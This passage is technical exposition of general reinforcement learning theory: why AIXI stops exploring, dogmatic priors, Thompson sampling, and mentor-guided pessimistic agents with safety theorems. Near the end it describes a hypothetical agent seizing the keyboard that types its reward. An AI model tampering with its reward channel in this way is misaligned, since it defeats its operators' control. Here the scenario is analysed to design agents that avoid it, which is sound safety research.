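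More data would not help, because the agent only collects data about staying. If the prior gave the true model a weight of 0.11 instead of 0.05, the agent would leave at once and receive a reward of 1 instead of 0.1 at every future step. The same change in weight would improve a predictor's bound on total log loss by only 1.1 bits.

The agent would also behave differently if it could return to the room. Leaving for one step to see what happens would then be worth 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1γ, which exceeds 0.1 when γ is above about 0.53. Bayesian agents explore when they expect the information to be worth the reward they give up to get it. The next results show that this exploration is not enough in general, even when each experiment gives up little reward.

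### Why AIXI stops exploring

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) give a small example in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives either 0 forever, or 0 until some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a weight of 1/2 to the possibility that the second action gives 0 forever, and spreads the other half over the possible values of i, with less weight on later steps. Its discount factor is 0.9.

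At the first step, trying the uncertain action once is worth 0.5875, and never trying it is worth 0.5, so the agent should explore. Now suppose it tries at step 100 and receives 0. That rules out every i up to 100 and raises the weight of "for ever" to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most

102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455

which is less than 0.5. The agent never tries again, so if the action begins to pay at step 1,000, the agent will never find out.

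Laurent Orseau proved that something like this happens to every Bayes-optimal agent whose class contains all computable environments, whatever positive weights it gives them. Orseau calls it the "good enough effect". In the proof that Leike gives, the agent faces a world μ with two actions:

1. The safe action pays 1/2. The exploratory action leads to a run of zero rewards, which is so long that exploring at step t leaves the agent with a value of at most 1/t.
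2. Suppose the agent explored infinitely often. Its forecasts for its own policy converge, so at those moments its own estimate of its future reward would also sink towards 0.
3. But μ is in the class and, being deterministic, never loses weight. The safe action pays 1/2 in μ, so the agent's estimate can never fall below w(μ)/2. This is a contradiction, so the agent must stop exploring after some step t₀.
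4. Take a second world that is identical to μ up to t₀, but in which the exploratory action pays 1 at every step after that. The agent sees the same history in both worlds, so it never explores after t₀. It earns 1/2 per step for ever when it could earn 1.

Steps 2 and 3 of the proof rely on realisability. The agent fails here even though its class contains the true world, and adding more worlds would not help.

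*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) says that researchers had conjectured that AIXI would learn to act optimally in every computable environment, and attributes its failure to do so to badly chosen priors. Orseau's theorem is stronger because it applies to every prior of the kind AIXI uses, though a bad prior can make the failure much worse.

### Bad universal priors

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow almost any computable policy. For any computable policy π, such as "do nothing", the version in Leike's thesis pairs every environment with a twin that behaves identically as long as the agent follows π, but gives 0 reward forever once the agent departs from it. The new prior assigns total weight 1 − ε to the twins and ε to the original mixture ξ.

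While the agent follows π, each environment and its twin make the same predictions, so no evidence can shift weight from the twins to the originals. If the agent departs from π, the twins give no reward, so it expects at most ε from departing. It therefore keeps following π as long as it expects more than ε from doing so. If π is to do nothing and ε = 0.01, the agent does nothing forever unless the reward it expects from doing nothing falls to 0.01 or below.

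This prior still gives every computable environment a positive weight, at least a hundredth of its old one. For a predictor, such a change raises the bound on total log loss by at most log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. The effect on an agent's rewards has no comparable limit. For example, suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. A dogmatic AIXI follows π and does worse than random guessing. (If it cared only about the next reward, it would predict well, because the threat of later zeros would not matter to it.)

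Another construction works for an agent that maximises reward over only its first m steps. The universal machine reads m random bits and uses them to scramble the agent's first m actions. Under the resulting prior, every action has the same expected consequences, so every policy is Bayes-optimal. Leike and Hutter consider such machines unnatural because the shortest program for this machine is more than m bits long. One could require that the universal machine and a reference machine can each simulate the other using a short translation program, but that requires choosing the reference machine.

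The results also undermine the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its average value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior, so AIXI has the highest score if the test uses AIXI's own prior. If the test uses a different universal prior, the same AIXI can score close to 0 while other agents score close to 1. Any computable policy, even "do nothing", gets nearly the maximum score under some universal prior. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to the choice of universal machine. Genewein and colleagues still treat universal AI as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence.

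### Why Pareto optimality is empty

A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. This definition doesn't use prior weights. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal in its class. But this is no reason to prefer AIXI in the class of all computable environments, because Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal there.

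For any policy π, no rival policy beats it in every environment in the class. A rival must differ from π somewhere, so there is a first history h after which the two choose different actions. One environment produces the observations and rewards in h, then gives a reward of 1 for ever if the agent takes π's next action and 0 for ever if it takes any other. The policy π does better than the rival there. This environment is in the class because it is computable even if π is not: its program needs to contain only the finite history h and one action.

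Every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that always walks into the nearest wall, because for each policy some computable world rewards what it does. Pareto optimality therefore gives no reason to prefer AIXI.

### Thompson sampling

A more demanding criterion is asymptotic optimality. It requires the agent's value to approach the highest value that any policy could still achieve in μ, whichever member of the class μ is. AIXI fails this test, but a simple change to how a Bayesian agent acts is enough to pass one version of it. William Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for choosing between options with unknown payoffs:

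1. Draw one model at random, using the posterior weights as probabilities.
2. Follow the best policy for that model for a while.
3. Draw again from the updated weights, and repeat.

In Leike's version, "a while" is an effective horizon, the number of steps that covers all but a small fraction ε of the discount weight. Since ε shrinks over time, the agent commits to each model for longer and longer.

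In the room example, each draw has a 5 per cent chance of selecting the true model, in which case the agent leaves and receives a reward of 1 for ever. After 60 draws, the chance that the agent is still in the room is below 5 per cent, and it eventually leaves with probability 1.

Leike proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class that contains μ. Writing V* for the highest value that any policy can achieve in μ after the history h, and π_T for Thompson sampling,

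E[ V* − V(π_T, μ; h) ] → 0

The theorem does not require the world to be Markov or free of traps, and places no further condition on the discount function.

The proof shows that the agent's forecasts become accurate for all the policies it might draw, because they converge for Thompson sampling, the policy it actually follows. In the long run, a finite set of models holds nearly all the posterior weight. Realisability ensures that μ is in this set. Each model in the set keeps at least some minimum weight, so Thompson sampling has at least a fixed chance of following that model's best policy. If the agent's forecasts for one of these policies stayed badly wrong, its forecasts for Thompson sampling would stay wrong by at least a fixed fraction as much, and so would not converge.

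Suppose the agent draws a model ρ from this set. Write π_ρ for the best policy in ρ and π_μ for the best policy in μ. Then

V(π_μ, μ) ≈ V(π_μ, ρ) ≤ V(π_ρ, ρ) ≈ V(π_ρ, μ)

The two approximations hold because the forecasts have become accurate, and the inequality holds because π_ρ is the best policy in ρ. The agent's policy is therefore nearly optimal in the true world.

Asymptotic optimality in mean allows the agent to make serious mistakes infinitely often, as long as their probability goes to zero. Leike gives an example in which a path to a higher reward might open at any time, so the agent has to keep checking. With γ = 0.9, each failed check reduces its value by at least 0.045, however late it occurs. The expected loss goes to zero because the checks become rarer, but the actual loss does not converge to zero.

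The theorem also does not bound how long learning takes. Suppose one slot machine pays 0.999, and one of a hundred others pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, a Bayes-optimal agent plays the first machine and over a hundred plays earns 0.1 less than the best machine would pay. A Thompson sampler tries about fifty machines on average before it finds the best one, and so earns about 50 less. Aslanides ran both kinds of agent on a ten-by-ten grid with one hidden source of reward. In 50 runs, Thompson sampling never found the source before step 50, and it took much longer to get started than the Bayesian agent. It still outperformed Q-learning with random exploration, a standard method that does not model the world.

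### Other ways to explore

Random exploration is much weaker in general environments. Cohen and colleagues note that an agent taking a random action with probability 1/t at step t may never learn about features that appear only at exponentially rare moments.

Two other Bayesian agents instead decide when to explore based on how much they expect to learn. BayesExp, designed by Tor Lattimore and Hutter, explores whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time. Its average shortfall from the best achievable value goes to zero, provided the effective horizon grows more slowly than time. Inq explores with a probability that depends on the expected information gain. Its shortfall goes to zero with probability 1 if discounting is geometric (a constant γ) or similar. Both agents use priors with finite entropy, which means the expected information needed to identify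 the true model is finite, so they can explore less and less.

*Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) studies optimistic agents, which act on the most favourable model they still consider possible. In the room example, an optimistic agent leaves immediately. Optimism helps because an agent discovers when it has overrated a policy but may never discover that it has underrated one. These agents work with finitely many models at a time, so they must add models as they go to cover a countable class.

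### When mistakes can be undone

Asymptotic optimality concerns how well an agent does from its present position, whereas regret also counts the reward it has already lost. Regret over the first m steps is the best policy's expected total reward minus the agent's. It is sublinear if it grows more slowly than m, so that the average loss per step goes to zero.

No agent can achieve this in every computable world. In some worlds, the first action fixes all later rewards, so nothing the agent learns afterwards can help. Two such worlds are enough to show the problem. In the first, action A gives a reward of 1 at every step and action B gives 0. In the second, the rewards are swapped. An agent that starts with A has a regret of m after m steps in the second world, and one that chooses by tossing a fair coin has an expected regret of m/2 in both.

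Leike therefore assumes that the world is recoverable. Suppose one agent follows the best policy from the start, while another behaves as badly as possible until it switches to the best policy at step t. In a recoverable world, the difference between their expected values from step t onwards shrinks to zero as t grows. Under this assumption and some conditions on the discount function, asymptotic optimality in mean implies sublinear regret, so Thompson sampling has sublinear regret in every recoverable world in its class.

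The discount function must give every step a positive weight, the weights must never increase, and the effective horizon must grow more slowly than t. Geometric discounting meets these conditions, but it makes recoverability a strong requirement. If undoing a mistake takes ten steps without reward in a world that otherwise gives a reward of 1 per step, the agent loses 65 per cent of the value at γ = 0.9, however late the mistake happens. If the horizon slowly lengthens instead, the loss from those ten steps eventually becomes negligible. With a growing horizon, any world with finitely many states is recoverable if some policy leads from each state to every other.

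A Bayes-optimal agent can also succeed under assumptions like these. Hutter proved that it is asymptotically optimal with probability 1 if its class contains only ergodic, finite-state Markov decision processes and its effective horizon grows without limit. Such an agent could explore the whole world from scratch at any time, and doing so would take up a shrinking share of its horizon. The theorem restricts the agent's class as well as the true world. Even in a world without traps, AIXI may avoid exploring because its class contains worlds with traps.

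### Why thorough exploration leads into traps

In the room example, suppose leaving really does give a reward of 0 for ever. Thompson sampling still leaves with probability 1, because no observation in the room lowers the 5 per cent weight of the other model. It then receives 0 for ever instead of 0.1. This does not violate asymptotic optimality, because no policy could do better once the agent has left. Sunehag and Hutter make the same point about an agent that can destroy itself, which makes no further errors after doing so.

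Cohen and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Their theorem covers agents whose value approaches the best achievable value with probability 1 in every computable environment, provided the true world never offers a value approaching the maximum of 1. For such an agent, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it no longer gets recognisable opportunities to bring about its destruction with more than some fixed probability.

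The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose some situation recurs for ever, and the agent tries a course of action there only five times. Some computable world matches the true one except that a sixth try leads to a reward of 1 for ever. The agent's history is the same in both worlds, so it can't tell them apart. It must therefore try a sixth time to be asymptotically optimal in the second world, and the same argument applies to the seventh try. If each try carries at least a 1 per cent risk of destruction, the chance of surviving a thousand tries is at most about 1 in 23,000, and the chance of surviving for ever is zero.

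Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version for agents whose shortfall vanishes only on average over time. They add that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything even in worlds that offer near-maximal rewards, which in their view makes AIXI's decision to stop exploring look reasonable.

A larger model class makes realisability easier to satisfy, but it also contains more worlds in which one further dangerous experiment brings a huge reward. The agent would not have to run these experiments if it could rule those worlds out in advance, but it can't do so when the class contains all computable worlds.

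Sunehag and Hutter consider an agent that first rules out every action that leads to disaster in at least one world in its class, and chooses optimistically among the rest. This rule can discard the best action, and in the two-world example it discards both actions. They conclude that no agent can guarantee good outcomes in general. Cohen and colleagues instead give up asymptotic optimality and let a mentor do the exploring.

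The table lists what each positive result assumes in addition to a countable class that contains μ.

| Result | Agent | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of its own future reward converge to the truth | Any Bayesian agent, including AIXI | None |
| Expected shortfall from the best achievable value goes to zero | Thompson sampling | None |
| Average shortfall over time goes to zero | BayesExp | Finite-entropy prior; effective horizon grows more slowly than time |
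| Shortfall goes to zero with probability 1 | Inq | Finite-entropy prior; geometric or similar discounting |
| Shortfall goes to zero with probability 1 | Bayes-optimal agent | Class contains only ergodic, finite-state Markov decision processes; effective horizon grows without limit |
| Regret is sublinear | Thompson sampling | Recoverable world; positive, non-increasing discount weights; effective horizon grows more slowly than time |

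## The guarantee that an agent matches its mentor

An agent that keeps trying everything eventually falls into any traps, but if it stops exploring, it may never find a better reward. A mentor, which is a person or trusted policy that can choose actions in the agent's place, can help with both problems. The agent learns about unfamiliar options by seeing what happens when the mentor picks them. It then aims only to do at least as well as the mentor, rather than as well as possible in every world.

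Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent of this kind, Mentee, alongside their proof that thorough exploration ends in destruction or incapacity. Mentee lets the mentor explore for bursts of various lengths, more often when Mentee expects to learn more. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero. In a simple simulated world where some mistakes were permanent, Mentee did better than both its weak mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

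Cohen and Hutter then designed a more cautious agent with the same kind of guarantee. Their proof assumes realisability for both the world and the mentor.

### The pessimistic agent

The agent has a countable class M of world-models, as usual, and a countable class P of mentor-models, each of which is a policy the mentor might be following. Every model in both classes has a positive prior weight. The agent updates the weights of the world-models after every step, but it updates the weights of the mentor-models only when the mentor has chosen the action.

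A number β between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic the agent is. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. Rank the world-models by posterior weight and take them from the top until their combined weight exceeds β.
2. Find each policy's lowest value in any of these top models, and select the policy whose lowest value is highest. Call that value Y.
3. Draw one world-model and one mentor-model at random, using the posterior weights as probabilities. Let X be the value of that mentor-model in that world-model.
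4. Draw a random positive number Z, for example between 0 and 2. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is zero, let the mentor choose the action. Otherwise, follow the policy from step 2.

The first two steps reverse Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent, which acts on the most favourable model it considers possible.

In the earlier room example, staying yields a reward of 0.1 per step. The agent gives weight 0.95 to the model in which leaving yields 0 forever and 0.05 to the one in which it yields 1. The first model is always among the top models, so the worst-case value of leaving is 0 for any β. The agent therefore stays, and Y is 0.1.

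Suppose the agent thinks the mentor is equally likely to leave at once or to stay forever. It asks only if it draws the favourable world-model (probability 0.05), it draws the mentor-model that leaves (probability 0.5), and Z is below 0.9 (probability 0.45). That happens on about 1.1 per cent of steps, so the agent first asks after about 89 steps on average. A mentor who knows that the outside is good then leaves, and the agent collects a reward of 1 from then on. A mentor who knows that the outside is bad stays. The weight of the mentor-model that leaves then drops to zero, and the agent never asks again. A Thompson-sampling agent would eventually have left in both cases.

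Swapping the two weights shows the effect of β. AIXI would then leave at once, and so would a pessimistic agent with β = 0.9. With β = 0.96, the top models include the unfavourable one, so the agent stays until the mentor chooses to leave.

### What the theorem guarantees

Write π_β for the agent's own policy from step 2 and π_m for the mentor's policy. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1,

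lim inf [ V(π_β, μ; h) − V(π_m, μ; h) ] ≥ 0

as the history h grows. In other words, for any margin, such as 0.01, there comes a time after which the value of the agent's policy never falls more than that margin below the mentor's. They also prove that the probability of asking the mentor goes to zero.

The theorem assumes that μ is in M, that π_m is in P, and that the discount factor γ is constant. It also assumes that every reward the agent actually receives is above some fixed positive number, which ensures that Y is zero only finitely often. The world does not have to be Markov or free of traps.

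The agent may keep asking forever, even though the probability that it asks goes to zero. For example, if it asked with probability 1/t at step t, it would ask infinitely often. The theorem also doesn't bound how long the agent takes to catch up with the mentor.

### Why the top models become accurate

The first part of the proof concerns the world-models. If μ is in M, it keeps some weight, and every other model either merges with it or loses all its weight. From this, Cohen and Hutter derive a result they call the merging of top opinions. With probability 1, the largest total variation distance between μ's forecasts of the agent's own future and those of any top model goes to zero.

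This doesn't follow immediately from what happens to each model separately, because the set of top models can change at every step. In the earlier example, model k outputs k zeros and then only ones, its prior weight is 2^(−k), and the data are all zeros. Each model eventually fails and drops to weight zero. But for every n, the model with the most weight after n zeros is model n, which has weight 1/2 and wrongly predicts a one at the next step.

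If the true model, "zeros for ever", is added with a weight of about one in a million, it has all but about two millionths of the weight after 40 zeros. In general, if the true model is in the class, the limits of the weights sum to 1. A finite set of models therefore ends up with nearly all the weight, and no other model can gain enough to become one of the top models. Each model in the finite set that still has weight in the limit merges with μ, so after some finite time all the top models are accurate.

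### Why the mentor can't stay ahead

The rest of the proof is by contradiction. Suppose the mentor's value exceeds the agent's by more than 0.07 infinitely often.

At those times, the agent asks with at least some fixed probability c. The true world-model keeps a minimum weight because μ is in M, and by the same martingale argument, the true mentor-model does too because π_m is in P. The probability of drawing both therefore stays above a positive constant. When the agent draws them, X is the mentor's real value, and Y is close to the real value of the agent's own policy because the top models have become accurate about it. So X exceeds Y by a clear margin, and the agent asks whenever Z is small enough.

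The agent asks the mentor with probability at least c, so its own future includes what happens under the mentor. As in the proof for Thompson sampling, forecasts for the agent's own behaviour can't converge while those for the mentor's next step stay wrong, so the top models also become accurate about that step. Here, an error about the mentor's next step is multiplied by at least c when it carries over to the forecasts for the agent's own behaviour.

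The mentor's advantage therefore can't come from that step. If it did, every top model would predict it, and following the mentor for one step before returning to π_β would have a higher worst-case value than π_β. This is impossible because π_β has the highest worst-case value of any policy. The advantage must come from later steps, so the mentor is still ahead one step later with at least a fixed probability. In that case, the agent asks again with probability at least c, and the same argument extends to two steps, then three, and so on.

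An advantage that begins only after k steps is worth at most γ^k. With γ = 0.9, this bound falls below 0.03 after 34 steps. This is a contradiction, because the proof requires more than that to remain of the original 0.07.

The argument also shows why it gives no useful rate of convergence. Suppose the true world-model and the true mentor-model each keep a weight of 0.1, and Z is small enough on 0.5 per cent of draws. Then c is 0.00005. An error about 34 consecutive steps of mentoring might change the agent's forecasts of its own future by only about 10^(−146) times the size of that error. A forecast error this small must vanish eventually, but that could take an extremely long time.

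If P doesn't contain the mentor's policy, the agent may never ask the mentor. Suppose the mentor would leave the room, but every mentor-model in P has the mentor staying. Then X is never above 0.1, so it never exceeds Y. The agent therefore stays for ever, even though M contains the true world.

The proof that the agent asks less and less uses a stronger form of the same result. It applies to every pair of a world-model and a mentor-model that keeps some weight in the limit, including false pairs. No such pair's prediction can keep exceeding what the agent gets by a fixed margin. Finitely many pairs end up with nearly all the weight, so X rarely exceeds Y by much, and Z is almost always larger than the difference.

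### A mentor who flips coins

The guarantee sets a minimum, and the agent can do better than its mentor. In an example from Cohen and Hutter, the agent chooses between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives a reward of 1/2. The mentor makes every choice by flipping a fair coin, so its value is always 3/4.

The agent's value must therefore stay near or above 3/4 at every late step, including those where it is about to choose tails. With γ = 0.9, alternating between tails and heads, starting with tails, has a value of 0.737, so after each tails the agent must choose heads more often than this alternation does. Cohen and Hutter prove that the long-run share of heads stays above 1/2, and for γ = 0.9 their argument gives at least 51 per cent. The agent probably chooses heads much more often than that, but 51 per cent is enough for an outside observer to discover eventually that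 the choices don't come from a fair coin.

Cohen and Hutter wondered whether the agent becomes indistinguishable from its mentor as β approaches 1. The example rules this out, since its result holds for every β.

They have only informal reasons to expect the agent to beat a human mentor in a complicated world. They tentatively suggest that people "very often" overlook patterns that are 99 per cent likely to be real, given what those people have observed, and an agent with β = 0.99 should be able to exploit such patterns. The argument is plausible, but it depends on how much reward the agent can still get after preparing for the worst of the models it takes seriously.

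### Whether a person can be on the list

The theorem assumes that P contains the mentor's exact policy, with the right probability for every action after every history. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that only tries to copy a person, the demonstrator, and similarly assumes that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known countable class.

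Countability is a mild restriction in theory. The programs that compute a policy form a countable list, and so do the ones that run in linear time. If a program could calculate the probabilities of a person's choices, that person's policy is on the first list. A mentor-model also has less to describe than a world-model, because it covers one person's choices and doesn't have to include the computer that runs the agent. An imitator needs only a list of mentor-models, whereas the pessimistic agent also needs a realistic list of world-models.

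Cohen and colleagues nevertheless consider the assumption infeasible in many contexts, because a computational model of a demonstrator will never match the real one exactly. Their theorems don't cover models that are only approximate. They think it plausible that if the best approximation in the class rarely causes certain bad events, the imitator will rarely cause them either, but leave this to later research.

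Even when the person is on the list, the prior weight may be far too small. The imitator keeps every model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of the models ranked at or above it. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these models gives, and it uses the probability left over to ask the demonstrator. If one model gives left and right the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives 0.5 to each, the imitator goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.2. Writing w for the prior weight of the true demonstrator-model, Cohen and colleagues prove that

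expected sum of (probability of asking)³ over all time ≤ (number of actions) · (24/w + 12) / α³

The true model stays among the kept models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, so α must be well below w. The bound therefore grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴. If the demonstrator takes ten more bits to describe, w falls by a factor of about a thousand and the bound rises by a factor of about a trillion. For a Bayesian mixture, ten more bits would add only about 7 to the bound on the total squared prediction error.

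The imitator can do far better than the bound. Cohen and colleagues tested it on a toy problem in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The class had about half a million demonstrator-models, including the true one. If the models start with equal weights, the bound is about 2 × 10^50. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which required a recommendation, the imitator queried the demonstrator about 487 times on average. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

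The imitator could also watch the demonstrator first and use the resulting posterior as its prior. If half of the weight is on models that confidently predict the wrong action, one observation nearly doubles the true model's weight. Twenty such observations would raise a weight of one in a million to nearly 1. This works less well if many false models behave almost exactly like the demonstrator, and it can't help if the model class doesn't include the demonstrator.

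A mentor's private knowledge causes a different problem. Suppose a hidden coin decides which of two doors pays, and the mentor can see the coin and picks the paying door, while the agent can't see it. The left door pays every time the mentor chooses it, but only half the time when the agent does. No single environment in the formal sense gives the right probability for "left pays" in both cases. Cohen and colleagues' strongest results require the environment to be "fair", meaning that an action's effect doesn't depend on who chose it. The pessimistic agent's theorem builds this condition into its definition of an environment, so it doesn't apply to a human mentor who acts on information that never reaches the agent.

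### The comparison starts from the present history

Like asymptotic optimality, the guarantee covers only performance from the history the agent has actually reached, so it does not account for any damage the agent has already done.

In the two-door example, the left door gives a reward of 0.5 per step for ever. Suppose the right door really leads to a trap that gives 1 per step for three steps and then 0.01 per step for ever. The final reward is 0.01 rather than 0 because the theorem requires positive rewards. The agent assigns a weight of 0.03 to the trap and 0.97 to a model in which the right door gives 1 per step for ever. With β = 0.95, its top models include only the second one. Y is therefore 1, no mentor-model can predict a higher value, and the agent goes right without asking. The mentor would have gone left. After three steps the agent receives only 0.01 per step, but the mentor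 would do no better from inside the trap, so the agent satisfies the guarantee. It still receives less reward than it would have if the mentor had acted from the start.

With β = 0.98, the top models would include the trap, and the worst-case value of the right door would be 0.28, so the agent would go left. Cohen and Hutter's separate safety theorem, on how a high β makes the agent avoid unprecedented events, needs stronger assumptions about the model class.

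A guarantee for an imitator can hold from the first step. Cohen and colleagues compare the distribution over whole histories that the imitator produces with the one that the demonstrator would have produced. If the environment and the demonstrator are fair, and the imitator never discards the true model, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions after t steps grows at most in proportion to t^(2/3). The divergence per step therefore goes to zero, but the total can still grow without limit, so the imitator and the demonstrator may lead to quite different events in the long run.

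### A guarantee without mentor-models

The Golden Handcuffs agent, from 2026, needs no list of mentor-models and has a bound for finite times. It is a Bayes-optimal agent with modified beliefs. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but some of its world-models also predict rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number the designers choose. Once the agent is receiving good rewards, this possible loss makes it wary of untried schemes.

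The agent can have several mentors, and one of them takes over in either of two situations:

- **Scheduled exploration:** at step t, with probability t^(−1/3), the agent picks a mentor at random and follows it for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps.
- **Low expectations:** if the best policy's value in the mixture ξ is −1 or less, a mentor acts instead of the agent.

At all other times, the agent takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under ξ. With γ = 0.9, the chance of starting a scheduled period is 10 per cent at step 1,000, and the period lasts about 12 steps. At step one million, the chance is 1 per cent and the period lasts about 23 steps.

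The theorem concerns the agent's shortfall at each step, which is the value of the best mentor from the current history minus the agent's value, or zero if the agent is ahead. It considers only mentors that the agent picks with probability at least ε. The stated bound is

expected total squared shortfall after T steps ≤ T^(2/3) · [ ln T / (4(1 − γ)) + 6(L + 1)² + 4(L + 2)² · ln(1/w(μ)) / ε² ] + smaller terms

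so the average squared shortfall per step falls roughly like T^(−1/3). The result is often described as sublinear regret against the best mentor. But this is not the regret defined earlier for recoverable worlds, because it again starts from the history reached and leaves out earlier damage.

The proof follows a chain much like the one for Thompson sampling. Write π_G for the agent's policy, τ for a mentor's policy, and V*(ξ) for the highest value that any policy has in the mixture. Then

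V(τ, μ) ≈ V(τ, ξ) ≤ V*(ξ) ≈ V(π_G, ξ) ≈ V(π_G, μ)

The first approximation holds because the agent regularly follows each mentor, so an error about a mentor is also an error about the agent's own future. The second holds because interruptions become rare, and the third because forecasts for the agent's own policy converge. All three depend on dominance, and therefore on μ being in the class. The second depends on it because dominance limits how often the agent's expectations can fall to −1. With L = 10, γ = 0.9 and a true model of weight 2^(−100), they fall that low at most about 6,900 times on average.

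The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing two sources of loss. If the agent explores with probability t^(−a), exploration adds about T^(1−a) to the total loss, and forecast errors about mentors add about T^(2a). The two terms are equal when a is 1/3, which makes each about T^(2/3).

The proof doesn't need a model of the mentors. It compares the true distribution over histories with the mixture's distribution under the same policy, so the mentors' action probabilities appear in both and cancel. The agent doesn't predict the mentors when it plans either, since it chooses its actions as if no mentor would ever take over. A mentor's policy can therefore be incomputable, but it can't rely on hidden information, because μ has to give the same probabilities whoever acts.

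To achieve this, the agent has to explore on a fixed schedule, even if its mentors have nothing left to teach it. With γ = 0.9, scheduled mentoring takes up at most about 35 per cent of the first million steps and 5 per cent of the first billion. The pessimistic agent asks its mentor only when, according to its models, the mentor might do better.

One step of the published proof is wrong as stated, although the rate is still correct. The proof uses the total variation distance between μ and ξ over the whole future at every step, and bounds the expected sum of the squared distances by ln(1/w(μ)). Suppose the true sequence is "zeros for a million steps, then ones", and the only other model is "zeros forever", with equal weight. The distance is 1/2 at each of the first million steps, so the sum of squares is at least 250,000, while the claimed bound is ln 2, or about 0.69. The bound becomes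 correct if the distance covers only the next n steps and the bound is multiplied by n. Because of discounting, the proof needs the distance over only about the next ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. The term with ln(1/w(μ)) is therefore multiplied by a factor of about that size, and the final bound still grows like T^(2/3) apart from logarithms.

The dependence on ln(1/w(μ)) is much weaker than the imitator's dependence on 1/w⁴, but the constants are large. No shortfall can exceed 1, so the total squared shortfall over T steps is at most T. With L = 10, γ = 0.9, a single mentor and a true model of weight 2^(−100), the published bound is larger than T until about 7 × 10^13 steps, and the corrected bound takes even longer to fall below T.

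## Safety guarantees that need a richer class

An agent that has already done permanent damage can still match its mentor from the present history onwards. Cohen and Hutter therefore prove a second theorem about their pessimistic agent, which limits the damage. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it will probably never be the first to cause an event of a given kind. This theorem requires the class to contain certain false worlds as well as the true environment μ.

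An event E is a set of histories that each end with an action. It happens when the agent's history enters the set. One example is the set of all histories in which the agent has just opened the right door.

### Why the true world is not enough

Suppose the left door gives a reward of 0.5 per step forever and the right door gives 1, but opening the right door also injures somebody, which the reward doesn't reflect. An agent whose class contains only μ predicts everything correctly and opens the right door. A pessimistic agent with the same class does the same, because μ is the only model it can treat as the worst case.

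Suppose the model class also contains a false world μ_E, which starts with a thousandth of μ's weight. It is identical to μ until the agent opens the right door, after which the reward is 0 forever. With β = 0.9995, the agent's top models include both worlds, so the worst-case value of the right door is 0 and the agent goes left. With β = 0.99, the top models include only μ, and the agent goes right.

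Before E, μ_E makes the same predictions as μ, so observations can't change the ratio of their weights, which stays at its starting value, c_E = w(μ_E)/w(μ). The twins in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior work in the same way, although those twins keep the agent following a bad policy.

Nobody knows in advance which model is true, so if the class contains a world ν, it must also contain ν_E for every event E the designers might want to avoid. Cohen and Hutter note that their theorem holds for any class with this closure property. The property is meant to cover bad events that nobody has listed, since designers who could list them all could simply forbid them.

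### The theorem on respecting precedent

The proof combines the fixed ratio with the martingale argument about the true model's weight:

1. The models outside the top set have a combined weight below 1 − β. If the weight of μ_E is above 1 − β, it must therefore be in the top set.
2. Before E happens, the weight of μ_E is c_E times the weight of μ. So μ_E is in the top set as long as the weight of μ is above (1 − β)/c_E.
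3. While μ_E is in the top set, any policy whose next action causes E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent chooses a policy with a higher worst-case value if there is one, and otherwise lets the mentor choose.
4. The agent can therefore cause E first only if the weight of μ falls to (1 − β)/c_E or below. By the martingale argument, the chance that this ever happens is at most (1 − β)/c_E divided by w(μ).

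This gives the theorem:

P(the agent never causes E first) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ))

The bound covers the agent's whole lifetime. It also covers many events at once, because the protection can fail only if the weight of μ falls too low. If that weight stays high enough to protect against E, it also protects against every event whose copy has at least the same relative weight as E's copy.

The required β can be very close to 1. If w(μ) = 2^(−20) and c_E = 2^(−10), the denominator is 2^(−30), or about 9.3 × 10^(−10). To keep the failure probability at 1 per cent, 1 − β must be about 9 × 10^(−12). If either μ or E takes ten more bits to describe, 1 − β must be about a thousand times smaller.

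Cohen and Hutter reply that the factor w(μ) matters less than it seems to. The mentor could act alone at first, and the agent could start from the resulting posterior, as the imitator can. If this raises the weight of μ to 1/2, 1 − β can be about 5 × 10^(−6), which is half a million times larger. However, this training doesn't raise c_E, because μ and μ_E make the same predictions as long as the mentor avoids E. If the mentor causes E and the rewards continue, μ_E is refuted and the agent may cause E too.

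A less extreme β may be enough for some dangers. Cohen and Hutter consider an agent whose operators type its reward on a keyboard. In one model, the reward is whatever somebody types, and in another it is how satisfied the operators are. Both models fit the data until the agent seizes the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that considers both models expects a low reward for seizing it, because the second model predicts that the operators would be unhappy. This requires only that the second model has substantial weight. Cohen and Hutter call the argument informal and say that such reassurance needs more rigour.

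### Classes limited by time and memory

To satisfy the closure condition, Cohen and Hutter use the class of all worlds that a program can simulate within certain limits on running time and memory. The true environment and its copies must be within these limits.

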